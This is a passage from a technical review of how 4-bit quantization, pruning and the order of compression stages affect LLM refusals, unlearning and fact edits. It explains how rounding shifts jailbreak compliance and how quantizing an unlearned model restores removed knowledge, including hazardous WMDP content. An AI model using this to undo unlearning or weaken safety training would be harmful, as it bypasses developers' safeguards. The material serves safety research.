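The scaled versions also help explain why perplexity doesn't reveal these shifts. As the rounding error shrinks, the loss recovers faster than refusals do. Halving Llama's rounding error roughly halved the change in compliance, from 10.3 to 5.8 points, but it cut the rise in loss on harmless text from 0.038 to 0.005, which is too small for most checks to detect. The curvature estimate for training stages roughly predicts this, since halving a change to the weights cuts the damage to the loss to about a quarter.

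### Other 4-bit methods

If the pattern of errors matters, different rounding methods should affect the same model differently. Kaya found that they do:

| 4-bit method | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | Model broken | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (a floating-point format) | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| GGUF (Q4_K_M) | −1.2 | +2.5 |

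Of the working quantized copies of Qwen2.5, the MXFP4 copy had the most damaged predictions on ordinary text, yet its compliance hardly changed. The number of bits didn't predict the change in compliance either. The GGUF format and a plain-rounding copy with smaller groups both used about 5 bits per weight, including overhead, but plain rounding still raised Qwen2.5's compliance by 4.1 points.

Quantization methods can also have similar effects on refusal without making similar errors. MXFP4's errors in Llama were almost perpendicular to those from plain rounding, with a typical cosine of 0.07, but both methods made the model refuse more. Kaya's AWQ copy of Llama showed no significant shift, whereas the refusal rate of the AWQ copy of the same model in Kadadekar's 51-version audit fell by 22.7 points. The prompts and software differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other,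 but "AWQ, 4-bit" is clearly too loose a description to predict safety.

Different quantization methods have much more similar effects on ordinary text. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Texts that produced large errors under one method usually did so under the other, and the average correlation between the two methods' errors was 0.82.

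### Small margins break first

A model's margin is the lead that its preferred option has over the alternative, for example the lead of a refusing first word over a compliant one. Suppose rounding adds an error to this lead that follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. A decision with margin m then flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A decision with a margin of 2σ flips about 2% of the time, and one with a margin of σ/4 about 40%.

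Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on reward models, which score answers so that a training run or selection program can pick the better one. In all 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula always predicted too many flips for reward models, typically by 20% to 45%, but it sometimes predicted far too few for three chat models acting as judges. Refusal may be more like the judges' task, since Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam also found more flips in refusals than random noise would predict. The refusals that flipped were the ones that were weakest in the original model.

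Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama describe the effect as a shrinking of margins rather than added noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula for the new margin as roughly c·m + b, where m is the original margin and c is usually below 1. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports that this predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinking alone cannot flip a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. A flip also requires a shift b or some leftover noise.

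Later tests of the shrinking account had mixed results. In the small decision-making model that *Sirius-Tiamat* examines, c stayed close to 1 while b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. Shewale and colleagues found that margins shrank under plain rounding, but allowing for this shrinkage improved the predictions in only 17 of their 30 combinations. The accounts differ on what happens to the margin, but under all of them most flips occur among the narrowest decisions.

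This explains which decisions are fragile better than it explains why a refusal rate rises or falls. Errors centred on zero flip narrow decisions in both directions, so the rate changes little if there are about as many narrow refusals as narrow compliances. The rate moves more when errors push many margins the same way. The real rounding errors probably did this in Kaya's two shifted models.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted changed token choices in 802 altered copies of 19 models. Alterations that moved a model's predictions equally far changed nearly the same number of choices, whether they came from GPTQ, pruning or random noise. They also lowered narrow margins about as often as they raised them. Felicio's texts were mostly mathematics, general knowledge and encyclopaedia articles, so the balance could be different for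 harmful requests. But the result fits Kaya's, with the size of the disturbance determining how many decisions change and its pattern determining which way they tend to change.

The effect of quantization on reward models also depends on the combination of model and method. Shewale and colleagues gave these models wrong but persuasive solutions to mathematics problems. The 4-bit method NF4 made one family of models easier to fool (73 decisions got worse and 35 got better) and another harder to fool (13 got worse and 41 got better).

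*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) attributes more to the model itself. Among the failures of quantized agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, only 0.18% were of a kind that the original model didn't already make. That can explain why a quantized model fails in the same ways as the original, but not why plain rounding made Llama refuse more jailbreaks while AWQ did not.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

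Arditi and colleagues had earlier traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal states. The further the state lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. In Kadadekar's audit, quantization hardly rotated this direction. It could still move the model's state along the direction, so Kaya measured how far the state had moved just before each reply.

The real 4-bit errors moved both models' states as expected, Qwen2.5's away from refusal (by 0.80) and Llama's slightly towards it (by 0.13), and the flipped errors moved them the opposite way. But one Gaussian error and MXFP4 also moved Qwen2.5's state away from refusal, by 0.66 and 0.61, without making it significantly more compliant. In the free-start test, the state of the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 moved even further (1.42), yet its compliance did not rise. Doubling the real error caused Llama's largest rise in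 refusals while moving its state away from refusal. Measuring a model's state therefore cannot replace testing what it writes.

In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the key-value cache in eleven models and proposed a different explanation for why models differ. They argue that the loss of refusals depends on whether the internal channels that carry refusal also have the extreme values that a quantizer has to accommodate. Kaya did not test whether this also holds for rounded weights.

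### Testing each copy against its original

Kaya recommends comparing every quantized copy with its own original on the same prompts, because the bit count, the method's name and the loss on ordinary text all failed to predict the shifts. Using the same prompts also makes the test more precise. In Llama's free-start test, about 17% of the labels changed, and running both versions on the same 400 prompts gave a margin of error of about 4 points for the net shift. The margin would have been about 7 points with a separate set of 400 prompts for each version, and about 8 points with the same 100 prompts for both.

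An 8-bit copy is a useful control because it shows how much the refusal rate moves when the weights barely change. It is also the safer choice where memory allows, since none of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. The original and the copy should run in the same software. Blagojevich and Sunderland studied two models that choose from fixed lists of options, and found that restarting the server or changing the software, batch size or low-level code altered up to 0.92% of decisions. Quantization to 4 bits altered 3.5% to 5.8%, but some effects of 8-bit quantization were too small to distinguish from the effects of those other changes.

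Three models with 3 or 4 billion weights cannot show how often these shifts occur or which direction is more common. Larger models may shift less. Among the Qwen3 reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, the share of decisions with margins below 2σ fell from 25% at 0.6 billion weights to 7% at 8 billion. Whether refusal margins also widen with model size is unknown. A large model with only a few narrow-margin refusals could still lose most of them if rounding error pushed them all toward compliance.

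## Why can quantization bring back knowledge that was unlearned?

Developers use unlearning to remove chosen knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted books or hazardous biology, from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Unlearning often changes the weights so little that rounding them can produce almost the same compressed model as if the unlearning had never happened. This effect is easier to analyse than rounding's effect on refusals, because it is hard to predict from the weights whether a rounded model will refuse more or less.

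### The rounding rule

In the simplest form of N-bit quantization, the values available to each group of weights are equally spaced, with a gap of

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. Each weight w goes to the nearest multiple of Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ).

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. At 4 bits, the step size Δ is 0.8/8 = 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.8/128 = 0.00625. The old value rounds to 0.31875 and the new one to 0.33125, so they stay distinct.

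Some changes smaller than Δ survive quantization. For example, a weight that moves from 0.345 to 0.355 crosses the boundary at 0.35, so its quantized value changes from 0.3 to 0.4. The boundaries are 0.1 apart, so if the weights are evenly spread, a move of 0.01 takes about a tenth of them across a boundary. Their quantized values change by 0.1 and the rest stay the same, so the average change is still 0.01.

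In a large model, these jumps add up to roughly the right total. If n weights each change by δ and all shift an output in the same direction, their total effect exceeds the random error from rounding by a factor of about √(nδ/Δ), or about 316 for a million weights in this example. An update spread over many weights should survive 4-bit rounding, even though rounding erases nine tenths of the individual changes.

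### What comes back at 4 bits

In practice, quantization brings back much of the unlearned knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets from the MUSE benchmark, one of BBC news articles and one based on the Harry Potter novels. The experiments started with 7B models trained on both the text to forget and related text to keep.

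The experiments tested two basic unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the unwanted text less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works like DPO but uses only the worse response in each pair. On their own, both methods destroyed the model's ability to answer questions about the text it was supposed to keep. The practical versions add either ordinary training on that text or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on it.

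The table gives verbatim recall, scored from 0 to 100. The model is prompted with the start of a passage it should have forgotten, and the score measures how closely its continuation matches the real one.

| Model | News: full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Books: full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent + training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
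| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + training on kept text | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + drift penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the unwanted text | 20.8 | – | 18.5 | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed little, but at 4 bits, three of the four news models recalled almost as much as the 4-bit copy of the original model. Zhang and colleagues report that unlearning methods that preserve utility left 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The 83% seems to be relative to the 4-bit copy of the original, since the paper gives 89% for a case where the unlearned model scored 75.6 and that copy scored 85.3.

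The models that had never seen the unwanted text did not improve after rounding, so the unlearned models must still have contained the knowledge. Rounding also reversed the side effects of unlearning. For the model unlearned with gradient ascent and a drift penalty, the score on questions about the news it was meant to keep rose from 23.1 to 45.8 at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to plain rounding on the news data.

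Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to small weight updates. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for pretraining Llama 3 8B. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) found that unlearning changed the weights of a 7B Llama 2 model by about 0.00003 on average. Adjacent values in their 4-bit format were 0.268 apart, so more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning.

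That overlap doesn't show that quantization erased the update, because it would be just as high if the update had survived. With changes this small, only about one weight in 9,000 should cross a quantization boundary, and those few large jumps could still preserve the whole update. Their finding that 83% of the weights had not changed at all is more revealing.

### Most of the weights never moved

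*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces the problem to rounding during unlearning. Much of the public code stores weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose values lie further apart as they get larger. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring values are about 0.002 apart. If a training step would change a weight of 0.32 by 0.00001, the result rounds back to the old value. This happens at every step, so the weight never changes.

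Such steps can change only weights smaller than about 0.004, because the neighbouring values of larger weights are too far apart. The update is therefore almost entirely in weights near zero. In the example with a largest weight of 0.8, everything between −0.05 and 0.05 rounds to zero at 4 bits, including all the weights that moved. None of them is near a boundary, so none jumps to another 4-bit value to make up for the lost changes. Under the simple rounding rule, the same happens in any group whose largest weight is above about 0.06.

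Yuan and Yuan tested this by changing only how the code rounds weights after each training step. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct. If a step is 1/200 of the gap between adjacent values the weight can take, it moves the weight by the full gap about once in 200 tries. They ran NPO on the news data with three random seeds and compressed the results to FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Verbatim recall was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding. Keeping the weights in 32 bits during training worked about as well.

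Those models had trained for ten passes, and the ones with stochastic rounding had changed 2.5 times as much as the ones with ordinary rounding, which could explain their robustness. In a second comparison, with training stopped earlier, 4-bit compression raised recall by 24.9 points after ordinary rounding and by about 2 points after either remedy. Training with 32-bit weights changed the model only 25% more than training with ordinary rounding, so the size of the change may contribute but is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

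Yuan and Yuan found that five of seven public unlearning repositories use ordinary bfloat16 rounding by default on a single GPU. One popular package switches to 32-bit weights when it runs on several GPUs, so the same recipe can pass or fail a quantization test depending on the hardware.

Frozen weights explain only part of the recovery, because very coarse 4-bit rounding still brought back some text after stochastic rounding. The compression settings also matter. In a test with one seed, GPTQ barely changed recall when each scale covered 64 to 256 weights, but raised it by 10 points when one scale covered a whole channel.

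### Larger updates and their cost

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the changes large enough to survive quantization by raising the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001. To limit the damage, they updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. For NPO combined with training on the kept text, this cut verbatim recall on the books data after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0.0. It also lowered the score for kept knowledge from 53.2 to 43.2. The side effects were worse with gradient ascent, which reduced accuracy on a truthfulness test from 35.1% to 0.2% even before compression. Using the high learning rate on all weights could destroy almost all of the kept knowledge.

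So larger updates survive rounding but harm other abilities, though this tradeoff may be milder than it looks. In a single run by Yuan and Yuan, just doubling the learning rate reduced recall after FP4 compression to 0.90. Doubling leaves a typical weight change far smaller than a 4-bit step, but fewer changes are lost to bfloat16 rounding. More precise storage avoids the need for a higher rate, but in the runs that stopped early, either remedy lowered the score for kept knowledge from 39.5 to about 36.

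### Unlearning methods that survive rounding

Several newer methods preserve unlearning much better after 4-bit quantization. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) train only an adapter, which can be trained at learning rates of 0.0001 or more. They then merge the adapter into the weights before rounding, so the update still has to survive rounding.

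*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes one matrix in each of a few layers that seem to store facts. Training pushes the model's internal state on unwanted text away from its original direction. A projection removes the parts of each update that would most affect how the model processes the text to be kept.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, work on one token at a time. For each token y of the unwanted text, they compute the margin

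m = z_y − log Σ exp(z_v),

where z_y is the model's raw score for that token and the sum runs over its strongest few alternatives, v. (Some of their runs also rescale the scores.) Training lowers the margin only where it is too high, and stops once enough tokens have fallen below a threshold. On the books data, the threshold is zero, so the unwanted token must be no more probable than its main rivals combined.

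These are the results on the books data. "Facts" is the score on questions about the novels.

| Method | Study | Verbatim: full precision | 4-bit | Facts: full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO + drift penalty | Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.0 | 49.2 | 23.3 | 36.0 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.0 | 71.3 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Margin self-correction | Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
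| KUDA | Fang and colleagues | 0.1 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Adapter, gradient ascent + drift penalty | Abitante and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adapter, NPO + training on kept text | Abitante and colleagues | 22.7 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Trained without the novels | Di Gennaro and colleagues | 14.5 | 14.0 | 30.3 | 24.4 |

The top two rows independently confirm the failure in older methods. Margin self-correction avoids it on the books but less completely on the news, where verbatim recall rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and the facts score from 19.4 to 28.8. The method also lowered the score for kept news, from 54.9 in the original model to 23.1 after unlearning. It trains adapters at a learning rate of 0.0001, so some of its robustness may come from the adapters rather than the margin.

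The adapter study's results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the models unlearned without adapters also recovered almost nothing at 4 bits. With NPO and training on the kept text, for example, verbatim recall of the books fell from 54.6 to 41.2 after rounding without an adapter. The adapter more clearly helped preserve the kept knowledge, whose score fell by only 1.6 points with it and by 9.9 without it. On the news data, several of the models had forgotten little even before rounding, with or without adapters.

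KUDA's unlearning also survived 4-bit rounding on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.8% before unlearning, 26.3% after it and 25.2% after rounding, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Rounding reduced general knowledge more, lowering the MMLU score from 60.6% to 52.9%. On the books data, the score for kept knowledge fell from 62.0 to 48.0. Most of that loss is probably a normal effect of 4-bit rounding, since the original model lost about as much in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

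Mishra and Mehreen build the quantization step into the training loss. They require the model's output scores on unwanted text to differ from the original's by at least half that step, and report that the forgetting then survives 4-bit rounding. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in output, which is how the fragile methods unlearn at full precision. The gap in outputs therefore doesn't guarantee large enough changes in the weights, though Mishra and Mehreen argue that it does.

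### Which other edits rounding can undo

The same argument applies to any late stage whose changed weights round back to their old values, including light preference training or a correction to a few facts. In one such case, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about famous people. Its score on those questions fell from 76.4 to 25.7, but 4-bit rounding raised it to 47.3, undoing a good part of the learned refusal. Pruning the smallest weights can have the same effect, because those are the weights that changed.

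Quantization may also undo changes made by RL, since RL usually changes the weights much less than SFT. But a small update can survive if it is spread over many weights that were free to move, so survival depends on how the training code stores weights as well as on the size of the update. An adapter kept at 16 bits beside a quantized model avoids the problem because it isn't rounded. This explanation doesn't cover unlearning applied to a model that is already compressed.

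If the argument is right, rounding should also move a model back towards an earlier checkpoint. If that were the main effect on safety training, 4-bit copies would consistently refuse less. But Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama refused more jailbreaks than the original, so lost updates cannot be the general explanation for changes in refusal.

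## How much does the order of stages matter?

In the two-weight example, running stage B before stage A avoided all the damage. If real pipelines worked that way, a developer could prevent some conflicts by swapping two stages, with no extra training or data. In experiments on language models, the order sometimes determines whether an earlier change survives, but the best order often differs between methods and models.

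Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering 417 combinations of fact editing, unlearning and compression. For editing, they used ordinary fine-tuning, the adapter method LoRA, and MEMIT, which calculates changes to a few layers so that the model gives new answers to chosen questions. For unlearning, they used gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus training on text to keep) and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal state when it processes hazardous text. They compressed the models by pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, or by quantizing with GPTQ or AWQ. Most runs used an 8B Llama 3 model.

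### Two measures of order

Suppose stage A edits some facts, stage B prunes the model, and κ_A is the model's score on the edited facts, from 0 to 1. The order-free error is how far the better of the two orders falls short of a perfect score:

order-free error = 1 − max[κ_A(B∘A(f)), κ_A(A∘B(f))].

Order sensitivity is the gap between the two orders:

order sensitivity = |κ_A(B∘A(f)) − κ_A(A∘B(f))|.

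When Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited Llama with MEMIT and then removed 25% of its weights with Wanda, the model scored 0.70 on the edited facts. When they pruned first and edited second, it scored 0.95. The order-free error, which is the error under the better order, is therefore 0.05. The order sensitivity, which is the difference between the two scores, is about 0.25 (0.24 before rounding the scores). The paper's formula for the order-free error uses the minimum of the two scores, but its text describes the maximum. The minimum would give an error of 0.30, and the paper reports 0.05, so the maximum is the right reading.

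A combination of stages can have a low order-free error and still be very sensitive to order. LoRA editing combined with gradient ascent has an order-free error of 0.00 and an order sensitivity of 1.00, because one order kept all the edits and the other kept none. Neither measure includes the score after a single stage, so readers need a separate baseline to tell whether the second stage did any harm.

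### Edits and unlearning on compressed models

The table gives scores on the edited facts with 25% pruning or 4-bit quantization. Without compression, the scores were 0.99 for fine-tuning, 0.89 for MEMIT and 1.00 for LoRA. Some of the compress-first scores are derived from the published error and sensitivity.

| Editing method | Compression | Edit first | Compress first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Wanda | 0.96 | 0.99 |
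| MEMIT | Wanda | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | Wanda | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | AWQ | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| MEMIT | GPTQ | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | GPTQ | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Pruning with Wanda before editing worked better for all three editors (fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT). With AWQ, compressing first was better for fine-tuning and LoRA, but the order changed MEMIT's score by only 0.01. With GPTQ, editing first was better, by a wide margin for fine-tuning and LoRA.

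Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't explain why the two quantization methods differ. One possible reason is that in the "compress first" runs, the team had to decompress most models before editing them and then compressed them again. After the first rounding, every weight is at one of the 4-bit values, so the second rounding could erase any edit smaller than half the gap between values. That would explain the GPTQ scores, but not why edits survived recompression with AWQ. The 4-bit GPTQ copy may also have been faulty. Its perplexity was 9.97, compared with 8.60 for the 3-bit copy, although the extra bit should have lowered it, so the advice to edit before GPTQ needs a second test.

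The largest pruning effect is doubtful too. MEMIT followed by Wanda scored 0.70 at 25% sparsity but 0.85 at 35%, although removing more weights should do more damage. The gap between the two orders was only 0.05 in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, 0.01 in a 9B Yi model and 0.00 in a 7B Mistral model. The base Llama model scored 0.995 on the edited facts after MEMIT, then Wanda, then RMU, and unlearning is unlikely to have repaired lost edits. The order of MEMIT and AWQ mattered more in Mistral, where the gap was 0.11, than in Llama, where it was 0.01.

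The evidence that compression harms edits is much clearer than the evidence on which order is best. Facts edited by fine-tuning scored 0.96 after Wanda pruning removed 25% of the weights, 0.65 after 45%, and 0.08 after 65%. General accuracy was a poor predictor of such losses. After 3-bit AWQ, all three edited models scored 50% or 51% on MMLU, but their scores on the edited facts were 0.83 for MEMIT, 0.70 for fine-tuning and 0.46 for LoRA.

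Unlearning generally worked less well on a model that was already compressed. Llama answered 58% of the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP correctly before unlearning and 29% after RMU; guessing would score 25%. Pruning 25% of the weights gave a score of 28.5% when done after RMU and 31.9% when done before. The gap between the two orders grew with heavier pruning, and with GPTQ it reached 18 points. With AWQ the two orders scored within two points, and neither brought back the knowledge that RMU had removed. In Mistral the order of RMU and Wanda made no difference. Removing 65% of the weights lowered the WMDP score to 26% without any unlearning, so this test is uninformative when pruning is very heavy.

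In combinations of editing and unlearning, the effect of order depended mostly on the unlearning method. Switching the order changed the score on edited facts by at most 0.01 with RMU, but by 0.40 to 0.67 with gradient difference. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested whether order had little effect with RMU and MEMIT because RMU changes layer 3 and MEMIT changes layers 4 to 8. When they made both methods change the same layers, the order still had almost no effect. They suggest that the two methods combine well because each makes a narrow, targeted change.

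With three stages, the best order depends on which goal matters most. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, pruning, then editing, then unlearning gave the best score on edited facts (0.99) but the worst WMDP score (34.7%). Unlearning, then editing, then pruning gave the best WMDP score (26.3%) but the worst score on edited facts (0.75). The paper's appendix recommends compressing early and editing last, but its main results favour unlearning before compression. The advice to edit last also does not fit this model, because both orders that ended with editing scored lower on the edited facts than both that began with it.

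### Pruning and quantization together

A developer who needs a very small model may both prune and quantize it. Harma and colleagues had proved that pruning should come first, but only for one simple form of each method. In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a more general rule, the Progressive Intensity Hypothesis, that the gentler method should come first and the harsher one last.

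A method's harshness here means how much accuracy a model loses when that method is used alone. Pruning is measured by the amount of quantization that would lower accuracy equally. Suppose a model's accuracy is 70% after quantization shrinks its weights to half their original size, and 60% after quantization shrinks them to a quarter. A pruned model that scores 65% is halfway between, so its pruning counts as equivalent to quantization by a factor of 3.

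Write P for pruning, Q for quantization and M for the model's quality. The advantage of quantizing first is

𝒜(Q→P) = M(P∘Q(f)) − M(Q∘P(f)).

The formal hypothesis is that this advantage grows as pruning becomes harsher relative to quantization. This claim is weaker than the rule of thumb, because the advantage could grow steadily and still be negative when pruning is the harsher method.

The theory starts from the simplest case, where pruning removes whole units and quantization affects only the units that remain. If pruning removes the same units in either order, the final models are identical. The order matters only when rounding changes which units pruning selects, which is more likely when the rounding is coarse. Kim and colleagues' proof also assumes that errors in one layer do not affect errors in another and that quality falls in proportion to the total squared error. Both assumptions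 are simplifications, since each layer of a real network takes the previous layer's output as its input.

They tested the idea on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, pruning 5% to 30% of each model and quantizing to between 4 and 8 bits. As predicted, the advantage of quantizing first grew as pruning became harsher relative to quantization. The table shows how much quantizing first raised perplexity, compared with pruning first, when they pruned 5%. Of the pruning methods, SparseGPT removes individual weights and SLEB removes whole blocks. The quantization method, QuaRot, rounds both the model's weights and the signals passing through it.

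| Bits | SparseGPT | SLEB |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.003 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.017 | +0.057 |
| 4 | +49.899 | +9.379 |

The zeros are a good check on the theory, because at 6 bits or more SLEB removed the same blocks in both orders. At 4 bits, quantizing first failed severely. At 8 bits, where quantizing first should be better according to the rule, it improved perplexity by only 0.001. Kim and colleagues note that the gain from the right order is often small in language models but much larger in image classifiers. Pruning first is therefore a reasonable default for a language model, since it avoids the severe failure at 4 bits and loses little at higher precision.

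Part of that failure may be specific to QuaRot, which rotates the weights to spread out extreme values before rounding. Kim and colleagues found that pruning rotated weights does far more damage than pruning the originals, especially at higher pruning rates. But the general pattern also held for other quantization methods, including plain rounding, and when they split the pruning into two rounds, one before quantization and one after.

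### Where distillation fits

Distillation is harder to place in the order because it is a form of training, and most post-training quantization leaves weights that ordinary training cannot update. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj, 2025) tested all six orders of pruning, distillation and quantization on a 3B Qwen2.5 model. Pruning removed 30% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, distillation used a 7B teacher and about 10,000 conversations, and quantization rounded the weights to 4 bits with NF4. When quantization was not last, the weights were converted back to higher precision for the remaining steps and quantized again at the end. All six models were therefore the same size, but four of them had been quantized twice.

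A judging model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for quality (correctness and relevance) and for how well they followed the prompt:

| Order | Perplexity | Answer quality | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Prune, distil, quantize | 5.0 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Distil, prune, quantize | 5.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Prune, quantize, distil | 5.6 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Distil, quantize, prune | 53.4 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
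| Quantize, distil, prune | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Quantize, prune, distil | 34.5 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Chhawri and colleagues recommend pruning, then distillation, then quantization, although another order produced a model that followed the prompt better. They attribute the three failures to early quantization, which they say loses information that later training needs. But the model that was pruned, quantized and then distilled was also trained after quantization, and it did almost as well as the best ones. In all three failures, pruning came after quantization, an order that also did badly at 4 bits in Kim and colleagues' tests. The collapse is still surprisingly severe, given that perplexity was 5.1 after pruning alone and 4.0 after quantization alone, so a software fault is possible.

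Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Prune-Quantize-Distill*, put distillation last instead. They worked with small image classifiers, removed half the weights, and used 8-bit quantization-aware training. The simulated rounding stays switched on during distillation, so the student can learn to correct for both pruning and quantization. They tested four of the six orders and kept the amount of training in each stage fixed. A ResNet-18 network reached these accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

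| Order | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Prune, quantize, distil | 79.6 |
| Prune, distil, quantize | 79.0 |
| Quantize, prune, distil | 78.5 |
| Quantize, distil, prune | 76.6 |

Two other networks gave the same ranking. The first two orders are only about half a point apart in each network, and Zhou and Shen report no repeated runs to show whether that gap is meaningful. The worst order prunes last, which left only the pruning stage's own training, a fifth of the total, to repair the damage. These networks also seem to have been far from fully trained. The uncompressed ResNet-18 scored 78.4%, while a much smaller network in the same paper reached 91.7% on the same photographs. Some of the differences between orders may therefore reflect how well each one used the remaining training.

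The two studies recommend different last stages mainly because they use different kinds of quantization. Distillation has to come before the final rounding with NF4, whereas with quantization-aware training it can come afterwards and correct the rounding errors. Both orders begin with pruning and leave time for training to repair the damage.

*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) compared pruning before distillation with the reverse order in 45 matched pairs, using a Llama model as the student and a 12B Gemma model as the teacher. The pairs covered five pruning levels, three choices of text for pruning and three for distillation. Pruning first scored higher in 31 pairs, but the average gain was only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.020 when pruning used a mixture of texts and 0.003 when it used text from a single source,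 a difference from zero that could easily be chance. The researchers ran each training once, with one random seed, and all the distill-first models came from three distilled models, so the pairs are not 45 independent trials.

The text used to guide pruning mattered far more than the order. Before pruning, the model solved 72.3% of a set of school mathematics problems. After the team pruned 10% of the model without distillation, it solved 70.8% when mathematics problems guided the pruning and 18.7% when books did.

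The order with the most support is pruning before 4-bit quantization and before any training meant to repair the model. The evidence comes from different models and methods, though pruning before distillation seems to help only a little. Rules about when to edit a model are much less reliable, since they change with the compression method and sometimes don't hold in another model. Unlearning before compression has somewhat better support than the editing rules, but most of it comes from versions of one Llama model.

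None of the four studies of pruning, quantization and distillation measured refusal, and the WMDP scores are so far the only results from these experiments on order that bear directly on safety. Salim and colleagues found that instruction following was the first ability to fail under pruning. Removing 30% of an 8B Llama model lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 0.74 to 0.41, while knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. Refusal might be similarly fragile, since it also comes from late training, but nobody has shown that the order with the lowest perplexity also keeps the most refusals.

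### Predicting conflicts in advance

Five stages can run in 120 different orders, too many for most teams to test. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) offers a shortcut called Def\Con, a flowchart that predicts whether a second defence will undo the first. It is designed for defences such as watermarks, privacy protection and resistance to tampered data, and groups them by whether they act before, during or after training.

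When both defences act at the same point, Def\Con's flowchart predicts a conflict if the second changes the whole model or dataset, because that could overwrite the first. When they act at different points, it predicts a conflict if the first relies on a weakness that the second removes, and otherwise predicts that the two are compatible. For example, an owner can watermark a model by training it to give a secret response to a hidden pattern. This is technically a backdoor, so a later defence that removes backdoors will probably remove the watermark too.

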